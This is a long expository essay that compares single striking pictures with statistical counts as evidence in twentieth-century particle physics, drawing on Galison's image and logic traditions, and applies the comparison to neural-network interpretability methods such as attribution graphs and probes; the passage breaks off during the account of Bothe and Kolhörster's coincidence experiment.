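# Single pictures and statistical counts as evidence in particle physics and in neural-network interpretability

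## Two ways of detecting particles, and two ways of studying a neural network

Particle physics studies the smallest constituents of matter and the forces between them. No microscope can show an electron in flight, so physicists learn about particles from the traces they leave in detectors. Some detectors produce pictures, in which a thin line marks a particle's path. Others produce counts, adding one each time something passes through and triggers a pulse of current. The historian of science Peter Galison organized his history of twentieth-century physics, *Image and Logic* (1997), around this difference. He asks how pictures and counts became the data on which physicists base their claims, and he follows two communities of experimenters who disagreed about what proves that a particle exists.

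Interpretability, a much younger field, now relies on two similar kinds of evidence. It studies how artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, arrive at their outputs. Its researchers sometimes support a claim with one striking picture or one example worked through in detail, and sometimes with a score averaged over thousands of inputs. Physicists argued for decades about how far to trust each kind of evidence, and the many cases in which one or the other succeeded or misled them are a useful place to start in judging the newer evidence.

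### How the detectors register a particle

A fast charged particle knocks electrons off the atoms it passes, leaving a trail of ions, which are atoms with an electric charge. Cloud chambers, bubble chambers and Geiger counters all depend on this trail but use it in different ways.

The cloud chamber, invented by the British physicist C. T. R. Wilson, holds a gas saturated with vapour. When the gas suddenly expands, it cools and can no longer hold all the vapour. The excess condenses first on any ions present, including those a charged particle leaves along its path. The droplets briefly mark that path, and a camera photographs them.

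Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber in the early 1950s. It contains a liquid, often hydrogen, under pressure and close to boiling. When the operators release the pressure, the liquid is hot enough to boil but has not started, and the first bubbles form along the path of a charged particle passing through. Cameras photograph the bubbles before the pressure returns. A liquid is far denser than a gas, so many more collisions take place inside the chamber. Physicists usually put either kind of chamber in a magnetic field, which bends the tracks. The curvature gives the particle's momentum, and the direction of the bend gives the sign of its charge.

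A Geiger counter (or Geiger-Müller counter) is a sealed tube of gas with a thin wire at high voltage down the middle. A passing particle frees a few electrons, and the wire attracts them so strongly that they free others on the way. The resulting avalanche produces a pulse of current, which is the same size whatever set it off. One pulse therefore shows when a particle passed and which tube it passed through, but not its direction, energy or identity. The counter is especially useful because physicists can wire several tubes into a circuit that registers a count only when two of them fire together (a coincidence), or when one fires and another does not (an anticoincidence).

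Physicists have also used three other instruments to detect particles. A nuclear emulsion is a thick photographic emulsion in which particles leave tracks of developed grains. In a spark chamber, sparks jump between metal plates along the path of the particle. A wire chamber is a set of fine wires whose electrical signals locate the path.

### Pictures that keep the form of an event, counts that keep its logic

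In *Abbild und Logik*, a German translation of passages from his book's introduction, Galison assigns cloud chambers, emulsions and bubble chambers to an image tradition. Its aim was to represent natural processes in their full complexity, in a picture so clear that it could be evidence on its own for a new particle or effect. A string of bubbles, for example, has the same shape as the particle's path. Galison calls this kind of representation "homomorphic" because it is meant to preserve form.

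Counters, spark chambers and wire chambers make up the logic tradition. The experimenter gives up the shape of the event and keeps certain yes-or-no facts about it, such as which iron plates in a stack a particle got through. Galison calls this "homologous" representation because the record preserves the logical relations between events. He illustrates it with cosmic-ray experiments from the 1930s, in which experimenters put one Geiger counter above a block of gold and another below it, and counted how often both fired at once. A particle that crosses the gold will fire both counters, but occasionally so will two separate particles that arrive together, perhaps as parts of the same shower from the upper atmosphere. A single double firing doesn't show which of these happened, so the evidence is the surplus of double firings over the number that chance would produce. A review of the book in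 American Scientist (1998) describes the evidence of this tradition as accumulations of "individually meaningless events".

The image tradition's characteristic proof was what Galison calls the golden event, a single picture so complete and so clearly free of distortion and background that nobody needs further data. Background means events that look like the sought effect but have another cause. Carl Anderson's 1932 photograph of the positron is one of Galison's examples. Galison does not claim that image physicists always relied on single pictures. Many of their results rested on thousands of carefully examined pictures, and by the 1960s bubble chambers were producing huge numbers of photographs. Even then, defenders of the method could say that anyone could inspect the pictures behind their statistics one at a time, whereas counter physicists had nothing comparable to inspect.

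This scheme groups the spark chamber with the counters, as physicists did at the time, even though a spark is as visible as a bubble. Galison notes that *Physics Abstracts*, the standard index to the literature, had no separate entry for spark chambers between 1957 and 1962; a reader had to look under "counters", and there under "spark". When the bubble chamber was new, its papers were listed under "cloud chamber". So, at least for the postwar years, Galison did not impose the grouping on his subjects.

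### Three continuities, and a count of careers

Galison calls these families of instruments traditions because of their continuity in teaching, technique and form of argument. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, a symposium on the book, Galison (1999) sums up the contrast in argument as "statistical-digital versus pictorial".

On the image side, it is easy to trace how skills passed from one physicist to the next. Robert Millikan learned Wilson's technique by studying his work and adapted it for the oil-drop experiments, which measured the charge of the electron. Millikan taught the cloud chamber to Anderson, Anderson taught Glaser, and many of Glaser's students joined the large bubble-chamber teams of the 1960s. Anyone who could measure tracks and knew photography could move from cloud chambers to emulsions or bubble chambers without starting again, and in the early 1960s bubble-chamber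 groups even passed track photographs on to emulsion groups. Counter physicists had different skills, chiefly in high voltages and circuit design. Galison quotes a 1972 report of the US National Academy of Sciences that described a doctoral student's work in each kind of group. A student in a spark-chamber group could help design apparatus and connect computers, while one in a bubble-chamber group would spend most of his effort on programs and procedures for picking relevant information out of pictures. Few people switched between the two kinds of work, and those who did tended to keep their old standards of proof. Galison mentions former bubble-chamber physicists who went on looking for golden events in electronic data.

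For the claim that few crossed, he has figures. Edward Barboni, in a doctoral dissertation at Cornell University in 1977, classified several thousand papers on weak interactions (the weak force is the one behind radioactive beta decay) by whether the physicists had used optical or electronic detectors. He then took pairs of successive papers and asked whether the type of detector had changed. Galison relabels the two types "image" and "logic":

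| First paper | Next paper: image | Next paper: logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 2,011 | 130 | 2,141 |
| Logic | 85 | 1,254 | 1,339 |
| Total | 2,096 | 1,384 | 3,480 |

In 3,265 of the 3,480 pairs, or about 94%, both papers belong to the same tradition. With these totals, about 52% would match by chance if physicists chose their detectors afresh each time. The excess is large, but it is less clear how much of it reflects loyalty to a way of arguing. A detector is expensive and lasts for years, so a group that owns one will publish several papers from it in a row whatever its members believe about evidence.

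Galison raises a different worry about the same figures. If physicists switch after 6% of their papers, someone could write about 17 papers in one tradition, then 17 in the other, and keep alternating. That person would belong equally to both traditions over a lifetime, yet 94% of the successive pairs would match. The table cannot exclude this, so Galison turns to individual careers. The editors of Enrico Fermi's collected works chose 270 texts, and none of his experiments used a cloud chamber, an emulsion or a bubble chamber. Frederick Reines, who with Clyde Cowan first detected the neutrino, had 316 publications by 1995. Only one belongs to the image tradition, a 1950 test of how reliable emulsions were as measuring devices. Within the image tradition, Cecil Powell, who developed the nuclear emulsion, worked only with visual methods from 1938 until his death in 1969 and never used a coincidence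 circuit. Galison selected these eminent men, so their careers prove little about the average physicist, but they do make the alternating career look unlikely. His case for the two traditions needs both the table of counts and a handful of detailed cases.

The historian Jeff Hughes, in the same symposium, calls this division "radically overdrawn" at times. He grants that the two camps competed in the 1950s and 1960s, but argues that before then the instruments more often complemented one another. His main example is a cloud chamber controlled by Geiger counters, which Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini built in 1932–33. His objection weakens a history in which the traditions stay separate until they merge in the electronic detectors of the 1980s. It weakens the distinction between two forms of argument much less, since one can tell a photograph from a count even when the same apparatus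 produces both.

### What each side held against the other

Counter physicists agreed that a detailed picture could be persuasive, but they doubted any case that rested on only a few pictures. A rare accident in the chamber, an awkward camera angle or a distortion in the liquid can produce a track that looks like a discovery. One counter physicist said of a single picture he had taken himself that anything can happen once. By the 1960s, they could cite a great many photographs that had misled experimenters and theorists and that nobody had managed to repeat.

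Image physicists replied that a counter experiment discards the details that would expose a mistake. A clear photograph shows the whole process, from the incoming particle to the last visible decay, and a physicist can follow the chain of causes along the tracks. If some unsuspected process also fires both counters, the count of double firings will include those events, and physicists can't tell from the count alone that it does.

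They also objected to selection. A counter experiment applies cuts, which are rules for deciding which events to record or keep, and it applies many of them before recording anything. If the circuit registers only particles that cross three counters in a row, an unknown particle that decays after the second counter leaves no record, and no later analysis can recover it. An emulsion, by contrast, records every charged particle that crosses it, and a bubble-chamber camera takes photographs at every expansion. Image physicists saw this passivity as a virtue because it kept the experimenter's theoretical expectations from shaping the data.

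The rival counter physicists saw the same passivity as a surrender of control. They asked how anyone could exclude a false result without seeing results as they came in, changing the arrangement and running the experiment again. They also objected to the division of work in the big bubble-chamber laboratories, where a physicist might have no part in running the machine. Galison reports that the counter physicists wanted to build, run and analyse their own experiments, and that without this control they did not consider themselves experimenters at all.

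The physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, thought that Galison had missed a simpler reason for choosing one detector over another. In *Where Engine Grease Meets Up With Experimental Results*, Panofsky (1997) points out that a bubble chamber has to expand before anyone knows whether something interesting will happen in it, which makes it difficult to pick out rare events against a large background of competing processes. He also complains that Galison leaves out the hybrid bubble chamber, in which electronics determine after each expansion whether to take a picture. The chamber was hard to beat for common processes that leave rich tracks, but physicists looking for one event in a million needed some way to select it. Both of Panofsky's remarks suggest that what physicists were looking for had as much to do with their choice of detector as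 their convictions about proof.

### Two kinds of reliability

Galison restates the conflict using a distinction from the philosopher Hartry Field. In Field's terms, a person walking among rocks has "world to head" reliability if she notices every rock in front of her, and "head to world" reliability if there is a rock in front of her whenever she believes there is one. She can have either kind without the other. If she saw rocks everywhere, she would never miss one, but many of her beliefs would be false. If she believed in a rock only after stubbing her toe on it, she would never be wrong but would overlook most of them.

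On Galison's reading, a good bubble chamber is meant to record every track on film, so that ideally no event is missed. Experimenters in the logic tradition are willing to give up this completeness to try to make sure that what they report really occurred. They do this by selecting events and by interfering with them, for example by placing a steel plate in the particles' path or applying a magnetic field.

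Statisticians have everyday names for closely related quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real events that a method reports. Precision is the share of reported events that are real. In symbols, if a method reports *T* real events and *F* false ones, and misses *M* real ones, then

sensitivity = *T* / (*T* + *M*), and precision = *T* / (*T* + *F*).

An invented example shows why the difference matters most when the event sought is rare. Suppose a million collisions include 1,000 of the kind a physicist wants. A generous method accepts 990 of them, so its sensitivity is 99%, but it also accepts 1% of the other 999,000 collisions. Those 9,990 false events reduce its precision to only 9%. A stricter method accepts just 600 of the wanted events and 6 false ones, which lowers sensitivity to 60% but raises precision to 99%. The strict method suits a physicist who wants to claim a discovery,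 but one who fears that it excludes something new will prefer the generous method and want to examine the events it accepted.

Field's definitions don't translate perfectly into statistics. They concern what happens whenever there is a rock, or whenever someone believes in one, while the two statistical measures are rates over a whole collection of cases. Thinking in rates is already the counter physicist's approach. Film also doesn't make an experiment sensitive on its own, because neutral particles leave no tracks and a person scanning photographs can overlook a clearly visible track.

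The golden event fits the scheme least well. A physicist who presents one perfect photograph is claiming that this one report is true, which is the second kind of reliability, rather than that she missed nothing. The image tradition relied on complete recording to capture the rare event on film, and on the richness of the picture to show that the event was what it seemed. Counter physicists mostly accepted the completeness, but disputed that a rich picture was enough to make the interpretation certain.

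### What goes on inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers that represents a text or an image and passes it through layers. Each layer produces a new list, in which every number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous list, adjusted by a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero. (Language models also use other arithmetic operations.) The final list is the output. In a language model, it gives a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It shows the network a vast number of examples and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that such networks are grown rather than built.

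A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Each layer produces a list of activations, and each position in that list is called a unit, or neuron. Each layer of a large language model has thousands of units. Anyone with access to the network can read every activation exactly, but thousands of numbers are not informative by themselves.

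Researchers therefore look for features, the variables that would make sense of the network's computation. One feature might respond to mentions of Paris, another to the past tense, and another to dog snouts in photographs. A feature rarely matches a single neuron, and researchers often look for it as a direction in the space of activations, which in practice means a set of weights for adding the activations together. In a toy layer with three units, the weights might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). If an input produces the activations (2, 0, 1), the strength of the feature is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If another input produces (0, 3, 0), the strength is 0. If the strength is high whenever the text concerns Paris and close to zero otherwise, a researcher may propose that this direction stands for Paris, but that is still a hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features as "unseen entities that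 we must posit and discover like subatomic particles in physics", and they leave open whether features are always directions.

A probe, by contrast, starts with a property that the researcher has already named. Suppose she wants to know whether a network represents the tense of a sentence. She labels 10,000 sentences as past or present, runs them through the network, and stores the activations from one layer. She then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations of 8,000 sentences, and tests it on the other 2,000. If it is right on 1,900 of those, its accuracy is 95%. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations and predict "past" when the sum exceeds some threshold, so they also pick out a direction, in this case one derived from labels that a person supplied.

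Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for understanding a machine that processes information: the goal of its computation, the procedure that reaches the goal, and the physical means that carry out the procedure. In a neural network, the physical level consists of multiplications on computer chips, which engineers understand almost completely. Interpretability researchers want to understand the other two levels, including what procedure a network uses to solve a task and why that procedure works on inputs that were not in its training data.

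Predicting the output correctly is not enough for this. Consider two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. One adds them in turn, and the other computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. They always give the same answer, but a correct explanation of how the first works would be false of the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore call an explanation faithful to a network, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's actual activations. They add that the whole enterprise depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the procedures networks learn.

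### Which method goes with which tradition

This report groups two interpretability methods with the image tradition because each gives the reader rich visual detail about a single unit or a single run. Feature visualization uses optimization to produce an input, usually an image. A program adjusts the image step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, and the researcher looks at the result to see what the unit detects. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output while the network processed one prompt.

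Probe accuracy belongs to the logic tradition, and so do other dataset-wide measures, such as the share of a network's behaviour that a proposed mechanism reproduces over many inputs. As with two counters on either side of a gold block, the evidence comes from the total over many cases. One right answer from a probe is almost no evidence, because a coin toss would be right half the time on a question with two equally common answers.

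The comparison with interpretability is this report's own. Galison wrote about physics, and no published work appears to have applied his distinction to interpretability. Of the three continuities he described, the comparison uses only the form of argument. It leaves out teaching and technique because it does not assume that interpretability researchers belong to rival camps. The same team may well use both attribution graphs and probes.

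An attribution graph resembles a bubble-chamber photograph fairly closely, because both show the course of one event in detail. Feature visualization resembles one only loosely, because an optimizer creates the image rather than recording an event that happened on its own.

A larger difference is that physicists cannot make the same cosmic ray arrive twice, whereas experiments on a neural network are perfectly repeatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress this, and also that observations of the network are exact and that a researcher can intervene at any point in its computation. The counter physicist's complaint that anything can happen once therefore applies differently to neural networks. A researcher who runs the same prompt a thousand times gets the same activations each time, so she has little reason to worry that a stray accident in the apparatus produced the result. She still has to test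 other prompts to find out whether the one she chose is typical.

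## What a single photograph could prove

A cosmic ray crosses a cloud chamber only once, so any claim a physicist makes about it has to rest on a single photograph. The strength of the claim depends on how many rival explanations the photograph rules out. Carl Anderson's photograph of the positron is the standard example, partly because his argument is short enough to follow in full.

### A track through a lead plate

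In 1930 Robert Millikan asked Anderson, his colleague at the California Institute of Technology, to measure the energies of cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. Anderson set a cloud chamber in the field of a powerful electromagnet and photographed the tracks that particles left in it. *The Picture That Was Not Reversed* (Cowan, 1982) reports that about as many tracks bent one way as the other, as if equal numbers of positive and negative particles were arriving. This was puzzling because physicists then knew of only two charged particles, the negative electron and the positive proton, which is nearly 2,000 times heavier. A slow proton leaves a dense track, but many of the slow, apparently positive particles had left thin ones.

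A curved track is ambiguous because a positive particle moving down bends the same way as a negative one moving up. Anderson suggested that the thin tracks came from ordinary electrons moving up. Millikan called this ridiculous and insisted that they came from protons. To settle the argument, Anderson fixed a lead plate across the chamber. A particle loses energy and momentum in the lead and bends more sharply afterward, so the more curved half of a track must be the half made after the particle left the plate.

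On 2 August 1932 he found a frame in which a lone track crossed the plate. Anderson (1933), in *The Positive Electron*, puts the magnetic field at 15,000 gauss. For a particle with the same amount of charge as an electron, the field and the curve give the momentum:

momentum × speed of light = 300 × *H* × *ρ*,

where *H* is the field in gauss, *ρ* is the radius of the curve in centimetres, and the answer is in electron volts (one electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). Below the plate *H* × *ρ* was 210,000, which means a radius of 14 cm and a result of 63 million electron volts. Above it *H* × *ρ* was 75,000, which means a radius of 5 cm and about 23 million. For a particle as light as an electron, moving this fast, these figures are also very nearly its energy. Anderson therefore describes a particle that entered the 6 mm plate with 63 million electron volts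 and left it with 23 million.

The particle had gone upwards, which few cosmic rays do. Once Anderson knew its direction, the way its track bent showed that its charge was positive. Everett Cox, the graduate student who had developed the film, worried that they were looking at it back to front, but Anderson was sure they were not. A mirror image would have made an ordinary electron look positive.

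The proton is positive too, but Anderson excluded it by the length of the track. A proton bent to a radius of 5 cm would have the same momentum but, because it is so heavy, much less kinetic energy. That energy is the square of the momentum divided by twice the mass, or 22.5² / (2 × 938) ≈ 0.27 million electron volts, where 22.5 is the momentum and 938 is the proton's mass in matching units. Anderson rounds this to 300,000 electron volts. Physicists had already measured that a proton of that energy travels about 5 mm in air before it stops. The upper part of the track ran for more than 5 cm with no noticeable change in curvature.

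Anderson then considered other explanations. An electron might have come down into the lead with 20 million electron volts and left with 60 million, but he dismissed this as untenable. A photon might also have struck a nucleus in the lead and knocked out two particles, one going up and one down. In that case the upward one would be a light positive particle, so the conclusion would stand.

The remaining possibility was that two unrelated electrons had crossed the chamber at the same instant and happened to line up at the plate. Anderson judged how likely this was from his own film, where a sharp track with so strong a curve appeared only about once in 500 exposures. If such tracks arrive independently, two will share a frame roughly once in 250,000 exposures. In 1,300 photographs, one would expect about 0.005 such pairs, and fewer still that met at the plate and looked like a single path.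 Bertozzi (2019), in *Establishing and Consolidating a Research Field*, attributes this multiplication to the philosopher Kent Staley, who uses it to argue that golden events are statistical evidence after all.

The photograph set only loose limits on the size of the particle's charge and on its mass. The particle lost energy in the lead almost twice as fast as Anderson's average for fast electrons. Allowing for measurement error, he put the rate below four times the electron's. Because the rate grows with the square of the charge, he put the charge below twice the electron's. He could say only that the mass was less than twenty electron masses.

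Within weeks, Anderson had more photographs like the first to support his claim. According to the encyclopedia entry *Positron, Discovery of*, he based his first short announcement, in 1932, on three tracks out of several hundred. By February 1933 he had found, in 1,300 photographs, 15 positive particles that had passed through the lead and could not be protons. One had crossed 11 mm of lead. A proton with the same curvature would have had only about 20 million electron volts, too little to get through. He had 600 or 700 positive tracks in total, but many were too short or too energetic to classify, and he still thought that a good number were protons.

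Several leading physicists were slow to accept the positive electron. Cowan quotes Robert Oppenheimer's recollection that Wolfgang Pauli thought it was nonsense and that Niels Bohr did not believe in it even when he visited Pasadena, where Anderson worked. Ernest Rutherford accepted it only in February 1933, when Blackett and Occhialini in Cambridge presented 13 photographs of their own, chosen from 700. According to a letter Millikan received from England, Blackett himself changed his mind because of the number of pictures he had collected.

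By May 1931 Paul Dirac had argued from his equation for the electron that a positively charged counterpart should exist and that experimenters could in principle make one. Cowan says that this played no part in Anderson's discovery. In a commentary printed with Cowan's article, Richard Feynman adds that most physicists had seen Dirac's extra particle as a problem with the theory rather than a prediction. Blackett and Occhialini later connected the theory to the discovery by showing that the positrons fitted Dirac's account, in which a high-energy photon turns into an electron and a positron. This explained to doubters where the new particles came from.

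### A particle described in advance

The physicists who found the omega-minus at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, had a prediction of its mass before they found it. By the early 1960s accelerators had produced many short-lived particles, and Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had each proposed a way of sorting them into families, known as the eightfold way. One family should have had ten members, but experimenters had found only nine. Physicists state masses as energies, in millions of electron volts (MeV). Four of the nine had a mass of 1,238 MeV, three had 1,385 and two had 1,532. Each step is 147 MeV, and one more gives 1,679. Barnes, Connolly and colleagues (1964), in *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three*, give the prediction as about 1,680 MeV.

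The missing particle also had to have negative charge and a strangeness of minus three. Strangeness is a number physicists assign to particles to account for which reactions happen quickly and which slowly. A particle this light with that strangeness has no quick way to decay, so it should last about a ten-billionth of a second, long enough to leave a visible track.

The team fired negative K mesons, or kaons, into an 80-inch bubble chamber full of liquid hydrogen and took about 100,000 pictures. In one of them they identified this sequence, which CERN's *Discovery of Omega minus* also sets out:

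- K⁻ + proton → Ω⁻ + K⁺ + K⁰
- Ω⁻ → Ξ⁰ + π⁻
- Ξ⁰ → Λ⁰ + π⁰
- Λ⁰ → proton + π⁻, while π⁰ → two photons

The letters K, Ξ, Λ and π stand for particles that physicists already knew. Those marked with a zero are neutral and leave no track, so the team had to work backwards from the charged particles at the end of the chain. If something breaks into two pieces with energies *E*₁ and *E*₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂, its mass *M* follows from

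*M*² = (*E*₁ + *E*₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|²,

in units where the speed of light is 1. Barnes and colleagues applied this reasoning link by link:

| What they combined | Resulting mass (MeV) | Identified as |
|---|---|---|
| Proton and π⁻ at the end of the chain | 1,116 ± 2 | Λ⁰ |
| Two photons | 135.1 ± 1.5 | π⁰ |
| Λ⁰ and π⁰ | 1,316 ± 4 | Ξ⁰ |
| Ξ⁰ and the other π⁻ | 1,686 ± 12 | Ω⁻ |
| Energy and momentum missing from the first collision | 500 ± 25 | K⁰ |

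Photons leave no tracks either, but by luck each of these two turned into an electron and a positron inside the liquid, so the team could measure them. Without measurements of both, nobody could have reconstructed the π⁰ from the picture, and the decay chain would have had a gap in the middle.

The geometry also had to fit an omega-minus decaying into a Ξ⁰ and a π⁻. The calculated path of the Ξ⁰, traced backward, passed within 1 mm of the end of the supposed omega-minus track but missed the original collision by 5 mm. The sideways momenta of the Ξ⁰ and the π⁻ balanced, which ruled out an unseen third decay product.

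Familiar particles that decay in flight also leave kinked tracks, so the team checked whether a known decay could have produced this kink. The particle leaving the kink had a sideways momentum of 248 ± 5 MeV/c. Of the ten known decays the team listed, nine can produce at most 236 MeV/c. The tenth, a rare decay of the negative Ξ, can reach 327 MeV/c, but the team rejected it because it would change strangeness by two units at once and would leave the Λ⁰ and the photons unexplained.

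The first three masses in the table match particles that were already known, so they would have shown that something unfamiliar had decayed into a Ξ⁰ and a pion even without the eightfold way's prediction. The prediction helped identify that unfamiliar object as a particular new particle. Suppose a misreading of the film could equally well have given any mass within a range of 1,000 MeV. The chance of it falling within 6 MeV of the predicted value would then be about 12 in 1,000. The agreement in charge and strangeness makes an accidental match even less likely.

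A footnote in the paper suggests that the same kind of evidence carried less weight without a prediction. Y. Eisenberg had published a possible example of this decay in 1954, when no theory included such a particle. The particle still counted as undiscovered when Brookhaven found it ten years later.

The prediction also had a drawback, because people knew from it what to look for. The team had analysed only part of the film when they published, and they had searched it for the more characteristic decays of the omega-minus. This was a selection guided by theory, much like the cuts for which image physicists criticised their rivals. But the film still existed, and anyone who distrusted the search could go back through the other frames. Other examples did follow, and Time's *The Eightfold Way* already mentions two omega-minus pictures in the 100,000.

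### Finding the frame

Anderson's chamber was sensitive for a fraction of a second after each expansion, and he could not predict when a cosmic ray would arrive. According to Cowan, he worked mostly at night, when the rest of the campus needed little electricity, and drove a 425-kilowatt generator as high as 600 kilowatts for short periods. In each cycle, an arc lamp flashed, the piston banged, and Anderson waited for the chamber to settle. Only a small fraction of his several thousand pictures contained a clear track.

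Other searches also found few examples. Bertozzi reports that in the 1920s Blackett looked for alpha particles that change nitrogen into oxygen and found six instances among some 415,000 tracks in 23,000 photographs. In 1947 George Rochester and Clifford Butler published two V-shaped tracks of an unknown kind, selected from about 5,000 pictures taken over about 1,500 hours of running.

Picking out such a frame requires knowing what ordinary ones look like. Physicists published atlases of typical cloud-chamber pictures in 1940 and 1952. Bertozzi says these were mainly meant to train young researchers to tell what was familiar from what might be new. Bubble chambers produced film too fast for physicists to examine it all themselves, so laboratories hired scanners, most of whom had no training in physics. A scanner projected each frame onto a table and checked it against a list of patterns,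 such as a track with a kink or a V with no track leading to it. When a frame matched, someone measured points along its tracks in views from several cameras, and a computer used the measurements to reconstruct the tracks as three-dimensional curves.

For the omega-minus, the published table gives two angles for each of eight tracks and a momentum for seven of them. The team also measured the gaps between bubbles, because a slower particle leaves a denser track. They expected the track they identified as the K⁺'s to be 1.9 times as dense as the least dense track possible, and measured 1.7 ± 0.2. Physics Today's *Omega minus* (1964) counts 33 physicists on the team, who also thanked the scanning and programming staffs in the paper for their "untiring efforts".

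Anderson's rules for accepting a candidate functioned much like a cut. He accepted a particle only if it had crossed the lead and its visible track was long enough and curved enough to exclude a proton. These rules reduced 600 or 700 positive tracks to 15.

Scanners also missed events, and laboratories often had two people scan the same film to estimate how many. If one scanner finds *a* events, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the film should contain about *a* × *b* / *c*. If *a* is 90, *b* is 80 and *c* is 72, the estimate is 100. The two scanners have found 98 between them, which leaves about two that neither found. The method assumes that the scanners miss events independently. It fails for a pattern that neither was told to look for, since both will miss it for the same reason.

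### A monopole on Valentine's Day

A magnetic monopole would be a particle with only one magnetic pole, whereas every magnet anyone has handled has both a north and a south. Dirac showed in 1931 that if monopoles exist, their magnetic charge must come in multiples of a fixed unit, and in the 1970s theories that unify the forces of nature began to predict extremely heavy ones. In 1975 P. Buford Price and three colleagues announced a monopole in cosmic rays on the basis of a single event, but Price's group later withdrew the claim.

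Blas Cabrera, at Stanford University, built a detector whose response to a monopole he could calculate exactly: a four-turn loop of superconducting niobium wire, 5 cm across. A monopole passing through such a loop permanently changes the current in it, whatever the monopole's mass or speed. A monopole with Dirac's unit of magnetic charge carries two flux quanta, the units in which physicists measure magnetic flux through a superconductor, so it should cause a jump of eight in a four-turn loop.

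At 1:53 on the afternoon of Sunday 14 February 1982, with nobody in the laboratory, the line on the chart recorder jumped by that amount, to within the 5% uncertainty of the measurement. Physics Today's *Cabrera counts flux quanta to find a Dirac monopole* describes how Cabrera checked for other causes. Neither power cuts nor a heat gun running close to the detector had produced such jumps. There had been no earthquake that day. A cosmic ray would have warmed the wire by about a hundredth of a degree, but the wire had to warm by five degrees to stop superconducting. He hit the apparatus 25 times with objects such as a screwdriver handle and got two jumps of up to six quanta, but both overshot and took hours to settle, while the jump on the chart was clean.

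Cabrera could not rule out a spontaneous release of stress in the wire. If the turns shifted slightly and altered the loop's inductance by 1%, the current would change by about the right amount. The record also contained 27 jumps larger than 0.2 quanta that no known disturbance explained, of which the Valentine's Day event was the biggest. Six of the 27 came during the 70% of the time when the room was empty. Jumps were therefore about eight times as frequent when people were present, which suggests that most had some ordinary cause in the room. Cabrera called the event "not yet a discovery". A theorist who heard him speak said nobody should be convinced by one event, but this was about as impressive as one event could be.

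Cabrera's next detector had three loops at right angles to one another, and he counted an event only if at least two of them responded together. He added sensors for vibration and stray magnetic fields. Physics Today's *No more Valentines* reports that by February 1984 he had increased the exposure, meaning area multiplied by time, almost a hundredfold and had seen nothing comparable. Groups at IBM and in Chicago found nothing either. A still larger detector, described in *A monopole flux limit from a large area induction detector* (1986), ran for seven months without a candidate. If monopoles exist but are so rare that Cabrera's whole search should have caught only one, the chance of catching it in the first hundredth of the exposure is about 1%, but he still did not know what had caused the jump.

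The counter physicist's remark in Galison that anything can happen once applies to Cabrera's chart, though he was not talking about Cabrera. A single occurrence gives no way to tell whether the event was an error.

### When one picture was enough

The omega-minus picture and the Valentine's Day jump each closely matched a number that theorists had published beforehand, but the picture had more internal detail. It contained five masses, a set of directions and a balance of momenta, and a mistaken interpretation could have failed on any of them. Cabrera had only the size and clean shape of one jump. It is much easier to imagine a slipping wire producing one right number than an accident in a bubble chamber producing five.

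A convincing picture also needed a small background that the physicist could estimate. Anderson could say how often his film contained the kind of track that two stray electrons would have to leave. Barnes and colleagues could calculate the sharpest kink each known decay could make. Cabrera ruled out several causes, but he had no estimate of how often the turns of a superconducting loop slip, so he could not say how surprising one slip in several months would be.

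Theory played a less consistent role. Anderson made his case from a detailed picture and a low background, without relying on Dirac's theory. But another of his photographs, from 1931, shows a heavy curved track that Cowan says neither an electron nor a proton could have made. It was a muon, a particle of intermediate mass that nobody expected, and Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer published the picture only in 1939, after other evidence had established the particle. Rochester and Butler, who had no prediction for their V-shaped tracks, had to wait for more of them. They saw none in 1948 or the first half of 1949. The Manchester group then moved its chamber up to the Pic du Midi in the Pyrenees, where cosmic rays are more energetic, and found 63 in 10,000 pictures within seven months. Physicists demanded less repetition when theory had predicted a particle, as with the omega-minus, but Cabrera's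 exact prediction could not make up for the lack of a second event.

Even a perfect photograph records only one particle, while the claim is about all particles of its kind. Galison points out that physicists rely here on something like a metaphysical version of the ergodic theorem, the principle in statistical mechanics that watching one container of gas for a long time is as good as watching many identical ones briefly. Full detail about one event is as useful as partial detail about many, provided that the events belong to a class whose members do not differ in any way that matters. Physicists have good reason to believe this of positrons, so one well-measured positron can represent the rest. But they cannot learn from it how common positrons are. To find out, Anderson had to go back to his other tracks and count the droplets along them. In *Cosmic-Ray Positive and Negative Electrons*,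 Anderson (1933) concluded from those counts and from measurements of energy loss in lead that the great majority of the positive particles in cosmic rays were positrons, not protons as he had supposed a few months before.

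## What counting could prove

Counter physicists used counts to measure how common a particle is, and also to show that something exists at all, as the golden event did in the image tradition. For that, they needed more events than other causes could produce, so much of their work went into finding out how many events those causes would produce.

### Two counters and a block of gold

In the 1920s most physicists thought cosmic rays were gamma rays, a very energetic form of light, because they could hardly imagine a particle getting through so much matter. On this view, the charged particles in their detectors were electrons that gamma rays had knocked out of nearby atoms. A very thin absorber should have stopped such electrons, according to Physics Today. To test the gamma-ray view, Bothe and Kolhörster (1929, *Das Wesen der Höhenstrahlung*, "The Nature of Cosmic Radiation") placed one Geiger-Müller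 counter above another and slid absorbers between them. For their main measurements they used a block of fine gold 4.1 cm thick, because a lead block would have had to be thicker and the whole apparatus larger.

Both counters left marks on a film that moved at about 1 cm per second. Bothe and Kolhörster counted two marks as a coincidence if they were less than 0.01 cm apart, meaning the counters had fired within a hundredth of a second of each other. Some of these pairs were bound to come from two unrelated particles, so a single pair could not show that one particle had passed through both counters.

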